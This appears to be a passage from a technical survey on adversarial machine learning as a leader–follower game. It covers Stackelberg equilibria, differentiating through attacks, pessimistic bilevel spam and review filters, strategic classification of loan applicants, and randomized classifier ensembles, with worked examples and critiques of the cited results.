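Neither concept requires the leader's cost to be convex in its own move. Suppose the learner chooses $w$ to minimise $-w^2+4wz-2z^2$ and the adversary chooses $z$ to maximise it. The adversary's best response is $z=w$, so the learner's cost becomes $w^2$, which has its minimum at $w=0$. If the adversary stayed at $z=0$, the learner's cost would instead be $-w^2$, and the learner could lower it by moving away from $w=0$. The pair $(0,0)$ is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Simultaneous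 gradient steps also converge to it if they are small enough.

Fiez and colleagues prove convergence when the follower best-responds and the leader uses the total derivative. They also prove convergence when both players take noisy gradient steps and the leader's step sizes shrink faster, which gives the follower time to adjust. The local versions of these results require a start near a suitable equilibrium, where the follower's Hessian is invertible and its response is stable. In a zero-sum game, the only stable stationary points of the idealised process are differential Stackelberg equilibria. In a general-sum game, the players can also cycle or settle at a point that is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

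The guarantee that the follower converges from any starting point is based on the assumption that the follower always approaches the same response to a given move by the leader. This assumption restores much of the certainty that convexity provided, but an adversary facing the two-ReLU network doesn't satisfy it.

Without that assumption, a differential equilibrium can be far from a real one. The false solution in Mirrlees's example satisfies all four conditions, because the follower's response there is a strict local minimum, while the true optimum fails them. A method with guaranteed convergence can therefore converge to the wrong answer. Even approximate local points can be computationally hard to find in the worst case.

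Fiez and colleagues also trained GANs with their method. They report that the leader's extra term prevented the cycling common in simultaneous training, and that some good solutions were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria. As in the earlier GAN experiments, these good results don't show that the follower found a global best response.

### Differentiating through the attack

Another way to anticipate the response avoids the inverse Hessian. The leader simulates a fixed number of the follower's gradient steps and differentiates through the whole calculation, which researchers call unrolling. If the follower updates

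$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta A_z(w,z_t),$$

then the derivative $s_t$ of its move with respect to $w$ follows

$$s_{t+1}=s_t-\eta\big(A_{zw}+A_{zz}s_t\big).$$

If $s_t$ converges, it stops changing when $A_{zw}+A_{zz}s=0$, which is the equation for the implicit gradient.

In the linear example, the correct value is $-1$. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $z=0$, ten steps give $-0.65$ and forty give $-0.985$. A learner that plans for ten steps would choose $w=-0.17$, and its cost against a full response would be 0.28 rather than 0.25. With forty steps it would choose $w=-0.007$, and the increase in cost would be negligible.

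Naveiro and Ríos Insua compare two ways to compute this derivative. The backward method runs the attack, stores every intermediate step and then works back through them. Its running time is proportional to the number of steps, but a 40-step attack on CIFAR-10 requires storing about 123,000 numbers per image. The forward method updates $s_t$ alongside the attack and doesn't store the earlier steps, but its running time grows with the number of variables the adversary controls, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. In their test on a simple quadratic game, the forward method's running time rose steadily with dimension, while the backward method's stayed almost constant.

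The comparison understates the memory needed by the forward method. In general, $s_t$ is a matrix with an entry for every pair of adversary and learner variables. With a million network weights and an image of 3,072 colour values, it would have about three billion entries, so the backward method is the more natural choice for training a large network.

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies unrolling to language models. The follower perturbs the model's numerical representations of words, and the leader trains the model while anticipating those perturbations. The paper reports better results on translation and language-understanding tasks than earlier adversarial methods, which held the perturbation fixed while updating the model.

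Unrolling gives the exact derivative for a follower that takes the unrolled steps from the same starting point, as long as the calculation is differentiable. It can do so even when the follower's problem has several minima. But the learner then prepares for one particular attack procedure rather than for a best response. With the two-ReLU network, an attack that starts at 0 moves right for negative $b$ and left for positive $b$, and the unrolled derivative misses the jump where $b$ changes sign.

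### Giving the adversary a different loss

Adversarial training usually has both players use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is the wrong objective for the adversary, whose goal is to make the network choose a wrong class.

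With three classes, maximizing the loss can conflict with causing a misclassification. Suppose one attack gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each wrong class 0.30, so the network still classifies the image correctly. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, so the network misclassifies the image. A zero-sum adversary chooses the first attack because its cross-entropy loss is higher, 0.92 against 0.80.

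Robey and colleagues therefore let the adversary maximise the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta^*),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big(f_w(x+\delta)_j-f_w(x+\delta)_y\big).$$

Here $f_w(x)_j$ is the score for class $j$, and $\ell$ is the learner's training loss. The adversary can run a separate search for each wrong class and keep the best result. Robey and colleagues report that this training gives robustness comparable to standard adversarial training without robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on new images late in training, and that the attack matches and sometimes outperforms leading alternatives.

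The better objective makes the learner's problem harder to analyse. Two attacks can be equally good for the adversary but give the learner different cross-entropy losses. The probabilities $(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.2)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, with the correct class first, both lie exactly on the decision boundary, but their losses are 0.92 and 0.69. The learner's loss can therefore jump when the adversary switches between such attacks. Danskin's theorem no longer justifies holding the attack fixed, because the learner isn't minimising its own worst-case loss.

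With only two classes, changing the loss mainly helps the search for attacks. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora reflect the learner's loss about the origin, so the adversary maximizes $-\ell(-m)$ instead of $\ell(m)$. Both losses rise as the margin $m$ falls, so the best attacks are the same. But at a margin of 10, the ordinary logistic loss has a slope of about $-0.00005$, while the reflected loss has a slope of almost $-1$. PGD therefore gets a useful gradient even when the network is very confident.

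Mianjy and Arora prove that their inner attack converges for two-layer networks. For linearly separable data, they also bound the number of iterations needed for the whole adversarial training process, whatever the network's width and initial weights. This is a stronger guarantee than convergence near an unknown equilibrium, but linearly separable data are an easy case that may not require a neural network.

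## Modelling an adversary whose problem is not convex

Gradient methods replace the adversary's best response with the result of a local search. Other researchers keep the best response but drop the assumption that the adversary's problem is convex. Some study evasion attacks such as spam, and others study strategic classification, in which people alter their own data to obtain a favourable decision.

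### Several best responses instead of one

Brückner and Scheffer's penalty for changing a message gave the adversary exactly one best response, so their pessimistic convention made no difference. Benfield and colleagues object that this assumes the adversary always picks the evasion that takes the least work. They want to allow for a spammer who has several equally good messages and sends the one that does the most damage. Their problem is

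$$\min_w\;\max_{\theta\in S(w)} F(w,\theta),\qquad S(w)=\arg\min_\theta f(w,\theta),$$

where $F$ is the learner's loss on its own data and the adversary's messages, $f$ is the adversary's loss, and $\theta$ describes the messages. Both functions must be twice continuously differentiable, but neither has to be convex.

The filter sees each message as a list of zeros and ones that records which words occur. To make the adversary's choice continuous, Benfield and colleagues let it control how often each word appears. For each word and each message they draw a random number $v$ between 0 and 1, and set the entry to

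$$t(v)=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(\alpha(v-\beta))+1\big).$$

With $\alpha=100$ and $\beta=0.7$, this is close to 1 when $v$ is above 0.7 and close to 0 when it is below, so the word appears in about 30% of messages. The adversary chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every word.

Benfield and colleagues prove that this adversary can have several best responses and a nonconvex problem. For a single message, replacing $\alpha$ by $-\alpha$ and $\beta$ by $2v-\beta$ leaves every entry unchanged. Both settings produce the same message and are equally bad for the learner, so this kind of tie doesn't require a pessimistic convention.

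Their experiments don't require one either. The adversary there generates only spam or fake reviews, and its loss is the logistic loss with the label reversed, so lowering a message's score always helps the adversary and hurts the learner. The adversary would like to remove every word with a positive weight and insert every word with a negative weight, and no other change could hurt the learner more. Strictly speaking, it has no best response, because $\tanh$ approaches its limits without reaching them.

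### Solving the pessimistic problem

The solution method has four steps:

1. Replace the condition that $\theta$ is a best response by $f(w,\theta)\le V(w)$, where $V(w)$ is the adversary's lowest possible cost. Ye used the same device.
2. Derive first-order conditions for the whole problem. These are $\nabla_w F=0$ and $\nabla_\theta F-\lambda\nabla_\theta f=0$ for some $\lambda\ge0$.
3. Add the equation $\nabla_\theta f=0$, because the first two don't ensure that the adversary has optimised anything.
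4. Write $\lambda$ as $\zeta^2$ to keep it non-negative, and solve the equations with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which repeatedly approximates them by linear ones and takes a cautious least-squares step.

$V$ does not appear in the final equations, so the learner does not have to solve the adversary's problem globally. But without $V$, the equations do not distinguish the global minimum from other local minima, so they admit the same false responses as before.

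The equations can also exclude the equilibrium. Since $\nabla_\theta f$ must be zero, the term with $\lambda$ vanishes and the second equation becomes $\nabla_\theta F=0$. In the linear example from the discussion of implicit gradients, the adversary minimises $wz+\tfrac12z^2$ and the learner's cost is $(w+\tfrac12)^2+z$. That cost has slope 1 in $z$, so the equations have no solution, although the game has an equilibrium at $w=0$. A least-squares solver can bring the errors close to zero only by letting $\zeta$ grow without limit while $w$ approaches $-\tfrac12$, the Nash equilibrium, where the learner's cost is higher than at $w=0$.

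Benfield and colleagues note that the conditions in the second step are also necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium of their min-max problem. Their theorem avoids the counterexample by assuming that the adversary's cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest best response. A cost with a smooth minimum, such as $z^2$, violates this assumption, because at a distance of 0.01 it has risen by only 0.0001. The assumption can hold when a fixed budget stops the adversary at a corner, where small changes in $w$ don't move it. So the method doesn't require convexity, but the replacement condition excludes the smooth, strongly convex adversary that earlier methods handled.

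### Spam and fake reviews

Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 68,338 emails and about 3.2 million reviews of phones and accessories. For each dataset, they trained on the earliest 2,000 texts, described by the 1,000 most common words, and tested on each later year separately. The $P_4$ score they used is high only if the classifier recognises both classes, so a filter that calls everything spam scores zero.

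On email, the new filters were no better than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001, and generally worse. In every year from 2003, at least one version outperformed Brückner and Scheffer's filter. The versions differ in how much data the adversary generates. A provider would have to choose one in advance, so picking the best for each year overstates the method's performance. On reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's filter was better from 2004 to 2006, but every version of the new one was better from 2012 to 2014. The 2012 to 2014 result is stronger evidence for the new method than the email results, because it doesn't depend on choosing a version with hindsight.

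The results depended heavily on the starting value of $\beta$, probably because $\alpha$ starts at 1,000. At that value, the slope of $t$ with respect to $\beta$ is around $10^{-40}$ when a random draw is 0.05 away from $\beta$. The adversary's equation can therefore hold to within rounding error almost anywhere, so the solver may barely move the data from where they started. The most reliable starting point imitated real messages.

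### Limiting the adversary by similarity

An unrestricted adversary may produce gibberish. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scam email that says an account "has been compromised". Benfield and colleagues use the language model BERT to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Rewording the scam to say that the account is in danger gives a similarity to the original of 0.992 and an adversary's loss of 0.869. A string of random letters gives a lower loss, 0.443, but a similarity of only 0.735. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the gibberish.

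The set of texts that meet this requirement need not be convex, so Brückner and Scheffer's theorem doesn't apply. Benfield and colleagues add multipliers for the constraint to their earlier equations and again use a version of the Levenberg–Marquardt method.

However, cosine similarity ignores length. For a filter with weights $(1,2)$ and a message with features $(3,1)$, multiplying the features by 0.1 lowers the score from 5 to 0.5 but leaves the similarity to the original message at 1. If the score is negative, multiplying the features by 10 makes it ten times as negative. The adversary can nearly always improve by rescaling, so it generally has no best response. The first-order conditions can hold only where rescaling makes no difference, which requires every altered message to have a score of exactly 0. Limiting length as well as angle would remove this difficulty.

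In the experiments, the adversary altered between one and ten texts. With the best settings for each year, the constrained classifier beat ordinary logistic regression on every test set, and its results varied much less between starting points than the unconstrained version's. But the typical effect was small. Over 100 random starts, the yearly median scores differed from logistic regression's by a combined distance of 0.007 to 0.021, so no single year's median differed by more than about 0.02. The loosest similarity limit, 0.9, gave the worst median results.

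*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) uses the same constraint for linear predictions of the quality of 4,898 wines, with 11 features each, and the prices of 414 houses, with 6 each. A seller wants the model to predict some price above the true one. Rescaling causes more trouble here, because a seller whose predicted price is 5 can reach a target of 6 by multiplying every feature by 1.2. The similarity stays at 1, and the learner's error on that house is the gap between the target and the true price, whatever weights the learner chooses. If all sellers can do this, the learner gains nothing by preparing for them, and the exact game reduces to ordinary regression on the unaltered data.

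Benfield and colleagues nevertheless report lower errors than ordinary regression when the adversary controls one wine or two houses. When it controls many more, the error rises back to about the level of ordinary regression. Since exact best responses would give the learner no reason to change its weights, the improvement probably depends on where the solver stopped. The test attacks also came from the kind of adversary the model assumes.

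They also use the altered data to identify vulnerable features, counting a feature as vulnerable if a small change to it is enough to fool the model. In the housing data, the adversary changed the distance to the nearest station most, and the transaction date and longitude least. But the adversary may barely change a feature because it has little weight in the prediction and altering it would achieve almost nothing.

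### Why this has not admitted deep networks

All three papers train linear or generalised linear models. The deep language model that produces the embeddings stays fixed. An altered embedding may not correspond to any text. In theory, the 2024 method allows a network with smooth activations, but each step solves a linear system whose matrix has a row and a column for every unknown. With 1,000 words, there are 3,001 unknowns and about nine million matrix entries. For a network with a million weights, the matrix would be far too large for an ordinary computer's memory.

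A gradient method such as the one in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) might scale further. But Stein and Zemkoho point out in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) that the pessimistic problem has attracted less attention than the optimistic one.

### Strategic classification

Suppose a bank publishes a rule for granting loans, and applicants adjust their finances or paperwork to satisfy it. The bank is the leader in this game, and the applicants are the followers. Unlike a spammer, an applicant may deserve the loan.

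The classifier computes a score $h(x)$ and outputs $f(x)=+1$ (accept) if the score is positive and $-1$ (reject) otherwise. An applicant with features $x$ changes them to the $z$ that maximises

$$f(z)-c(x,z),\qquad c(x,z)=\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\|x-z\|^2.$$

Acceptance raises $f$ by 2, so with $\epsilon=1$ a rejected applicant will move up to 2 units to be accepted.

As in Chen, Liu and Podimata's model, the gain from acceptance is a step function, so the applicant's problem is not convex even for a linear classifier. But the applicant only has to find the nearest accepted point, and a linear classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the weight vector $w$ has length 1, a rejected applicant with $h(x)\ge-2$ moves to $x-h(x)\,w$, and all other applicants stay where they are. For example, if $h(x)=0.6x_1+0.8x_2-3$, an applicant at $(1,1)$ has a score of $-1.6$ and moves to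 $(1.96,\,2.28)$, on the boundary, at a cost of 1.28.

The learner can therefore train a linear classifier without solving the applicants' problem numerically. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), Levanon and Rosenfeld took a more general approach and trained classifiers by differentiating through the response. They also applied it to recurrent networks, which process sequences of data. But according to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026), the approach relies on the model being convex in its inputs, which most networks are not.

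### How non-linearity changes the effective classifier

Once people respond, the classifier in effect accepts everyone within 2 units of its accepted region. For a linear classifier, this moves the boundary by 2 units. A learner who wants to accept honest scores above 0 can therefore publish a threshold of 2.

A non-linear boundary can change shape as well as position. If a network rejects a disc of radius 1.5 and accepts everyone around it, everyone in the disc can move out and the rejected region disappears. A network that accepts only a single point in effect accepts everyone within 2 units of it. No network, however large, can accept a small cluster of deserving applicants while rejecting undeserving ones within 2 units of a point it accepts. Strategic behaviour therefore removes some of the flexibility that people use neural networks for. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld explore the effects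 of non-linearity in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), and Geary and colleagues note that their experiments avoid computing best responses explicitly.

### The Lagrangian dual

Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, compute the responses by rewriting the problem of a rejected applicant without the step function:

$$\min_z\; c(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\ge\gamma,\quad c(x,z)\le2.$$

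The small positive number $\gamma$ ensures that the applicant ends up on the accepted side. If no point meets both constraints, the applicant stays put. The Lagrangian adds a multiplier for each constraint:

$$\mathcal L(z,\lambda,\mu)=c(x,z)-\lambda\,(h(z)-\gamma)+\mu\,(c(x,z)-2),\qquad \lambda,\mu\ge0.$$

If $z$ violates a constraint, raising its multiplier makes $\mathcal L$ as large as one likes. If $z$ satisfies both, the maximum over the multipliers is just the cost. Minimising over $z$ after maximising over the multipliers, $\min_z\max_{\lambda,\mu}\mathcal L$, therefore gives back the original problem. (The 2026 paper prints the term for $h$ with a plus sign, which would penalise acceptance.)

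The dual problem reverses the order to $\max_{\lambda,\mu}\min_z\mathcal L$. As in any zero-sum game, its value can't exceed that of the original problem, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. The gap is zero if the cost is convex, the score $h$ is concave and some point strictly satisfies both constraints.

We can check this on a linear case with one feature, an applicant at $-1$, the score $h(z)=z$ and $\epsilon=1$, as $\gamma$ shrinks to 0. The cost limit isn't binding, so $\mu=0$ and the Lagrangian is $\tfrac12(z+1)^2-\lambda z$. It is lowest at $z=\lambda-1$, where it equals $\lambda-\tfrac12\lambda^2$. The maximum of this expression is 0.5, at $\lambda=1$, which gives the right response, $z=0$, and the right cost.

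With a network there can be a gap. Consider

$$h(z)=-1+4\,\mathrm{relu}(z-1)-4\,\mathrm{relu}(z-2),$$

which stays at $-1$ up to $z=1$, rises to 3 at $z=2$ and is flat afterwards. An applicant at 0 should move to 1.25, where the score reaches 0, at a cost of 0.78. But the dual value is only 0.5, reached at $\lambda=0.5$. With that multiplier, the Lagrangian is equally low at $z=0$, where the classifier rejects the applicant, and at $z=2$, where the applicant pays 2. Neither is the best response.

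Geary and colleagues alternate small downhill steps in $z$ with uphill steps in the multipliers, which at best finds a local solution of the original problem, not a global solution of the dual. This search could settle at 1.25 despite the gap if it came close enough. But if an applicant starts at 0, where the score is flat, raising $\lambda$ never moves the search.

They claim that the method is guaranteed to find the best response if $h$ and $c$ are convex. But the guarantee needs $h$ to be concave, so that the accepted region is convex. With the convex score $h(z)=|z|-1$, the method could move an applicant from 0.1 to $-1$, although moving to 1 would give a lower $c$.

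### How close the computed responses come

After each search, Geary and colleagues check that the classifier accepts the new features and that they cost less than 2. If either check fails, they leave the applicant unchanged. Every manipulation they count is therefore one that the applicant would make, but they may miss others. The share of applicants who game the classifier in their results is thus a lower bound on the true share, and a method that finds more of them gets closer to it. This share doesn't show whether the applicants moved to the lowest-cost accepted point.

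The usual alternative is to replace $f$ by $h$ in the applicant's objective and follow the gradient. With a linear score and $\epsilon=1$, this moves every applicant by $w$. If $w$ has length 1, an applicant with a score of $-1.6$ moves to $-0.6$ and is still rejected, while one with a score of $-0.2$ overshoots to $0.8$. Geary and colleagues report that the Lagrangian method avoids both errors and reproduces the exact response on a simple two-dimensional data set with a linear classifier.

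Results on real data were less impressive. In the 2026 paper, Geary and colleagues used nine data sets and set the cost so that about half of all points could game a linear classifier trained on the original data. Against linear classifiers, their method found between 0.3% and 38% of all points. If the one-half figure applies to those same classifiers, that is about three quarters of the vulnerable points at best and under 1% at worst. The method still found more than the gradient method on every data set.

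They also tested networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs each. The Lagrangian method found 5% to 29% of points, and it found more than the gradient method did on eight of the nine data sets. Nobody knows the true share for these networks, but the linear results suggest it could be much higher.

### What accuracy the trained networks reach

The 2025 experiments trained networks on a data set of borrowers. An ordinary network classified 73.6% of them correctly when nobody altered their data, but only 50.0% after the Lagrangian response, no better than a coin toss. Training on those responses raised accuracy on altered data to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered data to 62.5%. Geary and colleagues acknowledge that such training can force deserving people to manipulate their data to be accepted.

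The 2026 paper adds a version that uses the total derivative, so that the learner accounts for how its weights change the response. The implicit gradient described earlier assumed an unconstrained follower, and Geary and colleagues extend it to a constrained one by differentiating the KKT conditions, including the multipliers. The table gives each network's accuracy after people respond, assuming that a person games the classifier if either the gradient method or the Lagrangian method finds a way to do so.

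| Data set | Ordinary training | Gradient response | Lagrangian response, held fixed | Lagrangian response, total derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8% | 67.6% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Credit card default | 81.6% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Employee | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
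| HR analytics | 78.8% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mobile | 62.2% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| Statlog | 71.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Water quality | 60.1% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 62.3% |

The total derivative gives the highest accuracy on six data sets and ties with ordinary training on a seventh, though several of these leads are within the margin of error. On the mobile data, the total derivative is more than 21 points less accurate than the version that holds the response fixed. Accuracy against true best responses could be lower or higher than these figures, because the missed manipulations include some by deserving applicants.

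It is also unclear why the total derivative should help. An applicant who games the classifier at the lowest cost ends up with a score of $\gamma$ whatever the weights, so a slight change in the weights doesn't change the learner's loss on that applicant. If the responses are exact, the total derivative of that loss is therefore zero for everyone who games the classifier.

Suppose a bank accepts scores above a threshold $t$, and an undeserving applicant has a score of $-1$. The applicant moves to the threshold as long as $t$ is below 1, and gives up once it is higher. The bank's loss is flat until $t$ reaches 1 and then drops, so below 1 the correct derivative is zero, even though raising the threshold far enough would help. Holding the applicant's response fixed gives the wrong derivative but, in this case, moves the threshold in the right direction. The gains in the table may come from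 ignoring applicants who game the classifier, or from errors in the responses, whose computation Geary and colleagues cut short during training to save time.

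## Randomising over classifiers or attacks

Game theorists have long dealt with nonconvex games by letting the players randomise. In a mixed strategy, the learner chooses probabilities for several classifiers and draws one of them for each message, as in Quadri's game with two networks. If it uses weights $w_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected loss against altered data $z$ is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L(w_i,z).$$

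The expected loss is linear in the probabilities, and therefore convex, however irregular $L$ is in the weights. The two-weight network from the introduction had zero loss at $(2,\,0.5)$ and at $(0.5,\,2)$, but a loss of 0.32 halfway between. A learner that uses each setting half the time has an expected loss of zero, because it averages the losses instead of the weights.

### A mixture of two filters

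Suppose a provider has two filters, and a spammer can either reword its messages or hide the text in an image. The table gives the share of spam that gets through.

| | Rewording | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 60% |
| Filter B | 50% | 20% |

If the provider wants to lower this share and the spammer wants to raise it, no pair of single moves is a Nash equilibrium. The spammer uses images against filter A, so the provider prefers filter B. The spammer then goes back to rewording, and the provider goes back to filter A.

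Suppose the provider uses filter A with probability $p$ and filter B otherwise. Rewording then gets $50-40p$ percent of spam through, and images get $20+40p$ percent through. The two are equal at $p=\tfrac38$, where 35% gets through whatever the spammer does. The spammer can guarantee itself the same 35% by choosing each attack half the time, so these two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. If the provider instead leads with a single filter, its best choice is filter B, and the spammer can get 50% through.

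This protection depends on the spammer not knowing which filter will handle a message. If the provider draws one filter, installs it and lets spammers probe it, 54% of spam gets through on average, which is worse than always using filter B. If the provider draws a new filter for every message, a spammer can still resend. A message that fools one of two equally likely filters has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts.

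When the game is not zero-sum, committing to a mixture can also beat the Nash equilibrium. Suppose making images lowers the spammer's payoff by the equivalent of 10 percentage points. In the new Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly and 35% of spam still gets through. But if the provider commits first to using filter A 49% of the time, the spammer chooses rewording because it is slightly more profitable than images, and only 30.4% gets through.

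The provider would like to get even closer to 50%, but at exactly 50% the spammer is indifferent, and if it chooses images, 40% gets through. A pessimistic leader therefore still has no best move. Randomising makes each player's expected cost linear in its own probabilities, but the follower's response can still jump when the leader's probabilities change.

### Gaussian strategies

A learner with continuous weights has infinitely many classifiers to mix. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) makes this manageable by restricting each player to a family of distributions with a few parameters. It starts from the simultaneous game of Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer. The learner chooses the mean and standard deviation of every weight, and the adversary does the same for every feature of every message.

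Their existence theorem requires each player to choose its parameters from a compact, convex set. The expected costs must be continuous, and each player's must be quasi-convex in its own parameters. The theorem therefore still needs a convexity condition on the costs, even though the players randomise. The expected cost is linear in the distribution but not in its mean and standard deviation, because an even mixture of two Gaussians is generally not a Gaussian.

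In the two-ReLU network with $b=0$, the adversary's cost is $-|x|+\tfrac12x^2$, which is $-0.5$ at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$. Choosing between these points by a coin toss also gives an expected cost of $-0.5$, but an adversary restricted to Gaussians can't do this. Averaging the parameters of two very narrow Gaussians around 1 and $-1$ gives a narrow Gaussian around 0, where the cost is about 0. The expected cost is therefore not quasi-convex in the Gaussian's parameters.

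A linear support vector machine meets the condition. A Gaussian weight equals its mean plus its standard deviation times standard normal noise. This expression is linear in the mean and standard deviation, so a cost that is convex in the weights is also convex in those two parameters. The same reasoning applies to the adversary. Rota Bulò and colleagues acknowledge that, for many non-linear kernels, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist if the adversary alters the inputs directly instead of the features.

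Uniqueness again depends on how the players interact. Let $c_L$ and $c_A$ be lower bounds on the curvature of each player's expected cost in its own parameters, and let $R$ be the average of the two matrices that describe how each player's gradient depends on the other's move. If the expected penalties are strongly convex and the expected losses are convex and smooth, the equilibrium is unique when

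$$c_L\,c_A>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest eigenvalue that $RR^\top$ can have. Their own classifier doesn't satisfy the conditions, because it has an intercept without a penalty. They keep it anyway, arguing that the heavier penalties needed for uniqueness could make the classifier less robust.

Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits, 75,419 emails, and about 12,000 PDF files, half of them malicious. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of legitimate examples and measured how many attacks it caught as the attacker made larger changes. In telling 1s from 3s, the new method did about as well as the earlier Nash method. In telling 6s from 7s, it did about as well as the support vector machine for invariances. On spam and PDF files, both it and the support vector machine were more robust to attack than the Nash method and ordinary training. On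 PDF files, this robustness came with slightly worse detection when nobody attacked.

Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to their method spreading weight more evenly over the words, so that a spammer has to change more of them. A single classifier can also have evenly spread weights, so the experiments support the training method more than randomising. The paper leaves open how the robustness relates to the use of distributions.

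### When a mixture beats a single classifier

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner choose any classifier with a continuous score, not just a linear one. The learner tries to minimise the error rate and the adversary tries to raise it. The adversary can move each input by a limited distance, and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, times either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance. With either penalty, the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The adversary moves only inputs near the decision boundary. The learner then does best to change its decisions there, so the original attack is no longer optimal.

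They also prove that a mixture can beat any single classifier. Given a classifier $h_1$, let $h_2$ be the best classifier against the best attack on $h_1$. With the penalty on the share of inputs moved, the learner's worst-case cost is lower if it uses $h_1$ with any probability $\alpha$ between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1, and $h_2$ otherwise, than if it uses $h_1$ alone.

This theorem depends on the penalty. Suppose $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.9$. The adversary used to gain $1-0.2=0.8$ by fooling $h_1$ on an input, and now gains at most $0.9-0.2=0.7$, because $h_2$ resists that attack. Some other inputs have become vulnerable because $h_2$ misclassifies them after a small change, but the adversary does not attack them because it would gain only $0.1-0.2=-0.1$. Without a penalty it would attack them too, and the theorem would not apply, since its range of probabilities is empty at $\lambda=0$.

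For CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues used adversarial training for the first network and trained the second on examples that fool the first. Their mixture used the first network with probability 0.8. They reported that it was 55% accurate under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On clean images it was slightly less accurate, at 80% compared with 83%.

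The gain disappeared under better attacks. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) found that the original attack averaged the networks' raw scores, although the defence picks one network at random and uses its prediction. In the paper's replication, accuracy fell from 60.7% under the original attack to 37.4% under an attack that averaged probabilities instead.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) identify a more general flaw. An attack that follows the gradient of the expected loss can fail to fool any network in the mixture, even when fooling one of them is easy. Suppose two equally likely filters give a spam message scores of $0.9+x_1$ and $0.9+x_2$, and the adversary can move the point $(x_1,x_2)$ a distance of 1 from the origin. Moving to $(-1,0)$ makes the first score negative, so the message gets through half the time. But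 the expected logistic loss is highest at about $(-0.71,-0.71)$, where both scores are 0.19 and both filters still block the message. The loss there is 0.60, compared with 0.54 at $(-1,0)$, so even a perfect search for the highest expected loss would pick the attack that fails.

Their alternative attack takes the classifiers one at a time, adjusts the perturbation to fool each one, and keeps an adjustment only if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise. For several network designs, mixtures built by Pinot and colleagues' method were less robust to this attack than a single adversarially trained network.

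A simple calculation suggests that the original 55% accuracy is impossible. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that an adversary can fool the second network on every input. If the first network resists attack on 42% of images, the adversary can fool it on the other 58% and cause an error with probability at least 0.8. On the remaining 42%, it can attack the second network and cause an error with probability 0.2. The error rate is then at least $0.58\times0.8+0.42\times0.2\approx0.55$, so accuracy can't exceed about 45%.

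### Mixed equilibria for networks

Pinot and colleagues did not settle whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, answer this for an adversary with a fixed budget and no penalty. The learner chooses any distribution $\mu$ over the weights. The adversary chooses any distribution $Q$ of altered examples that it can produce by moving each input at random within the budget while leaving the label unchanged. They prove that

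$$\inf_\mu\max_Q\;\mathbb E_{w\sim\mu,\;(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(w,x,y)=\max_Q\inf_\mu\;\mathbb E_{w\sim\mu,\;(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(w,x,y).$$

The loss must be non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, which means its value at a point can jump above the values nearby but not below them. It doesn't have to be convex in any variable. The expected loss is linear in each distribution, and the adversary's set of distributions is convex and compact, so a minimax theorem applies to the distributions.

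Because the two sides are equal, approximate Nash equilibria exist to any desired accuracy. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in the weights. Cross-entropy meets these conditions for a network with continuous activations if the weights and inputs are bounded. The error rate may not, because a tie counts as an error and an arbitrarily small change in the weights can turn it into a correct decision. With a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists.

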